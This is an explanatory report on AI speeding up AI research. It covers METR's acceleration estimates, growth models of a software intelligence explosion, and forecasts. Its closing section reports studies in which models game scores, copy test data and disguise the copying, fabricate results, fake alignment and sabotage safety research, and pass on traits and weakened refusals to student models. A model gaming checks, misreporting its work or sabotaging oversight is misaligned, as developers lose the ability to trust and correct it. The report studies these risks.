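The result depends on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible explanation for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide.

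METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old rate, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. Without AI, progress would have been 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation using the estimate for all developers gives about 1.3.

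This is much less than the eightfold increase in code or the fourfold gain reported in the staff survey, but still large. It also counts against Anthropic's view that doubling progress would take roughly a fortyfold gain in productivity, because progress may have nearly doubled and nothing in the company's figures suggests that its staff are anywhere near forty times as productive.

METR's researchers don't seem to have found what they hoped for. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up for the year.

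The biggest doubt about the estimate is whether it applies beyond benchmarks, which consist mostly of well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks. The InnovationEval and NeurIPS projects showed that models are much weaker at research without a clear score. If their ability to do that kind of research has improved at the usual rate, METR has measured the acceleration of the part of AI that is easiest to accelerate, a possibility it acknowledges. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw signs this could change soon.

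### Better measures

An index of finished models can show that progress has sped up, but it can't show which part of the research changed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Five of them would fill gaps in the current figures:

| Measure | What a company would record | What it could reveal |
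| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised comparisons | How people and AI perform on research tasks that the tester assigns by chance | The actual speed-up, without relying on self-reports |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, planning, checking AI's work and so on | Where the bottleneck has moved |
| Capital share | The portion of research spending that goes to compute and other capital instead of staff | Whether AI is taking over work that people used to do |
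| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributes to major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run | Whether AI has begun to direct research as well as carry it out |
| Reviews of past oversight | Errors that human reviewers missed at the time | Whether extra output brings extra hidden defects |

Data on how researchers spend their time may be the most useful addition to what companies already publish. If a team's code output doubles but the hours it spends checking code triple, the team may be no faster, even though a chart of code output would suggest a large speedup. If output doubles and checking takes the same number of hours as before, the AI's work may have become more reliable, or people may have stopped reading it carefully. Reviewing past errors could show which explanation is right.

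Data on capital share is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on research compute has a capital share of 75%. If it triples its compute budget without changing its staff spending, the share rises to 90%. The share might have risen because AI agents are using the new chips to do research that would once have needed more people, or because the same people are training larger models. For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

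They also suggest comparing safety researchers' gains with everyone else's. The four-times estimate is a median from research teams across Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether people who test models for dangerous behaviour gained as much as people who make models more capable. Safety work could easily gain less, because success is harder to measure. The randomised comparisons could settle this too, but they take a lot of effort, and METR's trouble with developers who won't work without AI would probably be worse at an AI company.

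Companies have also begun to publish their trends in pretraining loss. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki released the company's trend back to GPT-3.5 in November, and Kaplan released Anthropic's in December. Loss is harder to inflate than the amount of code written. But pretraining loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, so if AI mainly speeds up that stage, the loss curve won't show it.

### What outsiders can check

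Anyone with access to released models can test them and track how fast public models are improving. Outsiders can also estimate a company's headcount and compute use from public sources, as Chan and colleagues recommend. These estimates are rough, but they don't depend on what the company chooses to publish.

However, public models give a delayed and incomplete picture. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He writes that with only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

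Outsiders can't check most of the company figures because they don't have the underlying data, such as the session logs behind OpenAI's success rates or the 15,000 tasks behind Anthropic's index. Even simple numbers are hard to compare reliably. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google, while Anthropic's figure is over 80% of merged code. Google's engineers may rely on AI less, or the two companies may count differently.

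METR had far better access, but it couldn't publish much of what it learned. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, since explaining why its research got faster would help rivals do the same. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore know that the published evidence for the estimate is weaker than what METR saw, but they have to trust METR about what the redacted evidence adds.

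Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report matters because the public version was vaguer about how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but most readers would have imagined a speedup well short of double. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July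 models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access like that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Until something like this happens, anyone comparing the two companies has one independent estimate for Anthropic and mainly OpenAI's own account for OpenAI.

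## Could AI that improves AI make progress run away?

METR's figures suggest that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Faster progress brings better models sooner, which can speed up research further. But in all research, each discovery uses up one of the easier improvements, so the next one takes more work. The feedback could grow into an intelligence explosion, but only if it is strong enough to overcome this growing difficulty. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger, and about whether a shortage of chips would stop the process anyway.

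### Two versions of the same loop

A simple example comes from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose AI does all AI research, and its developer has a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

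If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The AI workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so physical limits would eventually slow the process. Until then, progress would keep accelerating without any new chips. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion.

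Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress slows down if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time, and speeds up if it grows by less than that.

### The growth model

Economists describe the same contest with a formula for the growth rate of software, g:

g = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research. E is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling effort makes software grow twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

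While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies add staff and equipment. If AI does all of it on fixed compute, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E gives:

g is proportional to S^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, so an explosion requires their ratio, r = λ/β, to be greater than 1. This ratio is the return to research effort, or roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

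With β set to 1, a small change in λ makes a large difference:

| λ (and r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 months |

A λ of 1.2 is unrealistic, since doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the rate of progress. But r would also be 1.2 if λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, and each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last. So r determines whether growth accelerates, but not by how much. Eth and Davidson assume for simplicity that λ is 1, so in their calculations an r of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last, not 23%.

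Progress can still be very fast when r is below 1. In one of their examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. They consider that roughly comparable to a year of recent AI progress, including the gains from new chips. Software progress slows substantially after that.

The formula assumes that AI has already taken over every research task, that experiments need no chips of their own, and that a new model takes no time to train. It treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one, and it keeps λ and β constant. Most of these simplifications make an explosion look easier than it would be. The formula also holds the number of chips fixed, which makes an explosion look harder, because real companies keep buying more.

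### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past progress, when people did the work. If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software efficiency doubles every 9 months and the number of researchers doubles every 12 months, r is about 1.3.

Eth and Davidson drew most of their estimates from Epoch AI:

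| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to current AI. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its range for r was 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't rule out a value below 1. The estimate in the last row of the table is much rougher. It divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer-science degrees.

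Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these figures miss. Improvements made after pretraining, such as better scaffolds, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities might plausibly double it again. Their best guess was then about 1 to 4. But compute grew quickly during the period they studied, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on that growth. To allow for fixed hardware, they cut their guess to about 0.5 to 2. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, if AI had fully automated the research, hardware stayed fixed and society didn't intervene.

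Each of these adjustments could move r from one side of 1 to the other, and there is little data on any of them. The historical record makes an explosion plausible, but the final range is based more on judgement than on measurement.

How far an explosion could go depends on how much better software can get. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10^26. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need only about a hundredth of the compute, which leaves room for six or seven doublings in efficiency. They expect the first fully automated researchers to need even larger training runs, which would leave more room. The brain estimate is very uncertain, though, and even if the brain is that efficient, AI might not find equally efficient algorithms within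 months.

### When AI can't do everything

Current AI can't do all of AI research, and the part it can't do may limit the whole. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster that work gets. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and 90% of the work becomes ten times faster. That part now takes 9 hours and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 hours and is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the 90% took no time, the project would still take 10 hours, so the overall speed-up can never be more than tenfold.

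The remaining 10% may also be the hardest to automate, since models are still much worse at choosing directions than at carrying out experiments. A company that relied on automated junior researchers, as Dean Ball suggests, might spend most of its time waiting for a few senior people to decide what was worth doing.

One reply, from Eth and Davidson, is that once AI can do 95% of the tasks, human researchers can all move to the other 5%, which then gets 20 times as much human effort as before. This helps only if those researchers are good at the remaining work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes this point by noting that the standard growth model implies that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is implausible, so is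 the idea that enough copies of a mediocre model could replace an excellent one.

Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of improvement that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, while efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more and more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough.

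The tasks people still do also limit research less severely if extra work on one task can partly make up for a lack of work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 when nothing can replace anything else. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share a of the tasks and has unlimited compute, total research can reach at most this multiple of what people would produce alone:

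(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, the limit is 10, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's calibrated value, it is about 370. Both limits assume unlimited compute, which no company has, so actual gains would be smaller. But the tenfold limit depends on the extreme assumption that research tasks can't substitute for one another at all.

Tadepalli estimates a separate r for each kind of improvement, and both must be greater than 1 for an explosion to occur. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

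These results make efficiency look like the main obstacle, but the capability figure may be too high. It relies on METR's time horizons, which come mostly from well-specified software tasks. If research judgement improves more slowly than coding, AI will take over research tasks more slowly than the model assumes. The model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers, and Tadepalli explicitly leaves out shortages of chips for experiments or training. The 49% is therefore best read as the chance of an explosion if those shortages don't prevent it.

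### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

An automated researcher can propose an experiment in seconds, but running it may still require thousands of chips for days. If new ideas always need more experiments, a growing AI workforce would soon be limited by compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers and research compute can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

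They also use σ, this time for people and chips. Suppose the two inputs matter equally at the start, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips:

| σ | Growth in effective research effort |
| --- | --- |
| 2.58 | About 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| Close to 0 | Almost none |

If σ is above 1, better research can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion still requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research, so a labour share of one-third would require an r above 3. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if discoveries made later ones easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI.

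Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The four companies did respond this way, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

However, the largest models also grew enormously, and so did the experiments needed to improve them. In another version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu therefore measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Such experiments had become more expensive, even relative to wages, although each chip-hour had become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that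 extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because they are based on different assumptions about what researchers need from compute. A company that studies small models can do far more with today's chips than it could in 2014, but one that has to test every idea near the frontier may be no better off, because frontier models have grown as well.

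Neither estimate is strong evidence. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures didn't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption especially weakens the version based on frontier experiments, because it makes the number of possible experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If the true ratio stayed the same for ten years, getting it wrong wouldn't bias the estimates, but if it changed, both could be wrong.

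Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and spend more time on scaffolds, which need little compute to test. They could also learn from much smaller models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

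Small experiments help less than this example suggests. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run 1,000 times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Better algorithms don't help either in this version of their model, because they raise the standard of frontier models as fast as they improve the experiments. AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments to escape the limit. That may be possible, since designing informative experiments is a research skill, but the GPT-4 result isn't evidence that the savings can keep growing.

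Some discoveries may also be useful only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms had improved by about 2.5 times a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. If that pattern continues, a company whose compute stopped growing would gradually run out of ideas that worked at its scale. Past estimates of r would then be too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

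Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call for experiments in their 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both.

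Data could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu among those who have raised this problem. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of web text seems to be a one-time gain, but AI could help build new practice environments for reinforcement learning.

Training time looks like a less serious obstacle. If the first automated training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, by Eth and Davidson's calculation. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. However, a company that uses its efficiency gains to shorten training has less left over to improve the next model. Training time would therefore probably delay an explosion, and might prevent one if r were only slightly above 1.

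### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback as it works today, while people still do part of the research. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software improves when research effort increases;
- how much research effort increases when models get better;
- how much models get better when software improves.

The feedback can sustain an acceleration by itself only if the product is greater than 1, so one weak link can undo the effect of two strong ones. For example, a brilliant model contributes little if its developer can't test its ideas, and efficient software doesn't help much unless it makes models better at research.

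They measure model ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They use past data to set the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

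Actual gains seem to have been smaller. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If staff became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's survey suggested, productivity rose about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, it would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same period. Even 9% is probably too high, because the survey probably overstated the productivity gain and employees' work is only one part of research effort.

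This result depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the first quantity 1. They also list an estimate by Ho that efficiency across all stages of development improves tenfold a year. With that figure, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the estimated gain. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than assumed, the threshold would be higher.

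Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. The evidence that it is strengthening is better than the evidence that it can't yet sustain itself. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average over the past two years probably understates the effect of the latest models.

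The feedback could also become self-sustaining for only some kinds of work. AI might get rapidly better at optimising code and training recipes, while its ability to learn on the job or judge a business plan improved at the usual pace. Or progress might speed up only briefly. If a kernel already runs at 50% of its maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. After AI had made such gains, progress would again depend on the parts of research that AI hadn't sped up.

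### Three possible outcomes

In a stall, each round of automation brings less progress than the one before, because ideas run out too quickly or because people, data or experiments hold the work back. A stall could begin with such rapid progress that anyone who saw only the first few months could easily mistake it for an explosion. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes only three days. With a fixed supply of chips, AI would make about five years of progress at the early-2025 rate in the first year, 1.5 years in the second and one year in the third.

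AI progress could instead compound steadily, with AI carrying out most of the research and people choosing the goals. Progress would stay fast because companies kept adding chips. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This scenario is the closest to what companies describe today, but it depends on outside resources that can run short. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

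In a closed loop, AI progress keeps accelerating even if the developer adds no people or chips. Full automation isn't enough to cause this, because diminishing returns, which I. J. Good's argument leaves out, would still make research stall if r were below 1. Full automation may not be necessary either. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion still happens if their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough.

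Faster progress is weak evidence of a closed loop, because all three outcomes could begin with it. It would be much stronger evidence if progress kept accelerating after a company's compute and staff had stopped growing. No leading developer has offered such a test, because all of them are expanding as fast as they can.

People may also influence the outcome. Eth and Davidson compare the situation to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell. If people slow AI down when it seems too fast and speed it up when it seems too slow, growth could stay fairly steady, even though no value of r would naturally keep it steady for long.

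### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on 25 interviews held in August and September 2025. Twenty participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

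Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder for AI. Two thought validating ideas was the harder problem, since a model can easily produce thousands of ideas but may not recognise the good ones. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

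Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. There is good reason to take the company researchers seriously, because they have seen internal progress that outsiders haven't. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have a financial interest in high expectations. Academics have incentives too, and one participant said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being seen as "a bit of a crackpot".

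The sample can't show how common each view is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before most of the progress described in this report.

### Forecasts

Recent forecasts vary widely, partly because they are about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
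| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts surveyed by METR, August 2025 | Growth in effective compute becomes three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 8% |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI exists that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Within a year, a superintelligence exists that could overthrow the government, if nothing slows AI down | 1 in 3 |
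| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% |

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. Cunningham and colleagues report METR's survey and Clark's forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's account of Christiano's estimate.

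Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% estimates are compatible because an AI might be able to build its own successor but make it only slightly better. Progress would then stall or continue steadily, and Clark's event would have happened without Erdil's.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into a single year that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

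One of his reasons is that AI has advanced quickly in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This is good evidence that AI can improve quickly at the parts of AI research that have a clear score, but his forecast also requires AI to become good at choosing research directions.

A reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like this. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly agrees. He thinks current models lack basic learning abilities and that it is "totally wrong" to suppose a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. So he is predicting that AI research will change sooner than most office jobs, and that prediction is hard to confirm or refute from an ordinary user's experience.

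In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel had planned a debate, but the two agreed on more than he expected. Neither thought the gap between 20% and over 50% was huge, and both said that even 20% was high enough for the world to need a plan.

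## What could go wrong when AI helps build its successor?

A model that helps build its successor could cause harm even if AI progress doesn't accelerate out of control. It could pass on its own flaws through the data it writes or the answers it grades, or optimize the successor for a score that doesn't measure what the developer wants. If the model were misaligned, meaning it had aims its developers didn't intend, it might also interfere with the research on purpose. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has defences against them, and could leave a few people in control of the most capable AI. Experiments have shown that models can pass on traits and get high scores without doing the task as intended, but the evidence for the other dangers rests more on argument than on experiments.

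### Flaws that pass through training data

A model that writes training data can pass on any habit that shows in its text. If its sample conversations contain flattery, the successor will learn to flatter, but a developer can look for flattery and remove it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

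1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

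The student often names the teacher's animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 answers and also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoned through problems.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One explanation is that the instruction to love cats slightly changes the probabilities of many unrelated tokens, including digits. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher, so an adjustment that reproduces the teacher's digits can also make it more likely to output "cat". In the original experiments, the effect occurred only when the teacher and student had the same base model or were two models that behaved very similarly.

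Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. It also tended to disappear when they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Morgulis and Hewitt, in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex idea such as "AI is superior to humans".

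*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) confirms part of this. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. But more data strengthened the effect, and full training also passed on the preference when the dataset was far larger. Developers train on enormous datasets, so they can't assume that full training protects them.

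In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models inherit a safety problem from their teachers. They weakened two teacher models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless questions. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student did so for 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unweakened teacher. The student's increase of 54 percentage points was therefore 61% of the teacher's 88-point increase.

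Llama-2 students inherited damage only from severely weakened teachers, and then only 25% to 32% of it. A Llama-2 teacher that gave unsafe answers 45% of the time produced a student that gave them 5% of the time. Both models were small by current standards, and König and colleagues used a form of LoRA, so the percentages may not hold for large training runs.

A model that only grades answers has a much narrower channel for influencing a student, because the student never sees the grader's writing. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented words or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal then scored. The students' preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by a few per cent, and the animals that students named hardly changed. Kim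 and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They did find that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could affect what students wrote.

The risk from hidden traits is therefore greatest when a successor starts from the same pretrained model as the model that writes its data. A successor pretrained from scratch has different weights, so hidden transfer should be much weaker. Some traits have passed between different models through ordinary text, but Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges could often find traces of them by reading the data.

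### Research tuned to the wrong score

If an automated researcher raises its score without doing the intended work (reward hacking), the developer may keep a change that makes the successor look better without improving it.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts when they could do the work honestly. One task is like predicting how much customers will spend when the same customers appear in both the training data and the test. A program can score well by looking up each customer's past spending, but it will do badly on new customers. *BAITBENCH* used a hidden test with new cases to catch this.

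Seven agents gamed the score in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 60.2% in the half of the runs where the instructions didn't mention validity, and there the agents could be said to have done what they were told. It was still 54.0% in the other half, where the instructions warned against such shortcuts. The warning did help with some models, such as GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Most of the agents weren't confused, since six of the seven had named the shortcut or questioned the method in the large majority of their cheating runs.

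*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to building a successor. Agents had ten hours and one chip to improve a small language model, and the rules forbade training it on the test questions. An AI judge found 23 violations among the agents added in a later round of testing. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into the training data and renamed functions, which made the copying harder to notice.

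Opus 4.6 had the highest average score but also the most violations, in 12 of its 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, less than two points behind, with no violations. Capable agents can evidently do this work without cheating, and developers may be able to train them to do so.

AI systems can game a score without bad intent. In a pilot study, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found severe gaming on 5 of 12 scientific tasks, such as reporting a score from only the easier part of a test. The original projects often lacked clear definitions of the score or complete testing code. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent followed the rules but never checked whether its score was the right one. Extra measures and human checks between runs reduced the problem but did not solve it. This kind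 of failure may be harder to catch in a successor, because an audit for rule-breaking would not detect it.

Developers can't rely on the agents' reports to reveal the problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its creators inspected.

Learning to reward hack can also make a model misbehave in other ways. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with tests that the models could cheat. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research. A likely reason is that models have already learned to associate cheating with bad intentions, so rewarding the cheating also strengthens the intentions. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward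 Hacking* (2026) found a milder effect, in which training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3. One remedy it tested was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. This remedy may not be dependable, since another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

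The other remedy was to train the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model endorsed this view and defended it in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. A developer who only asked the model for its opinions would have thought the remedy had worked.

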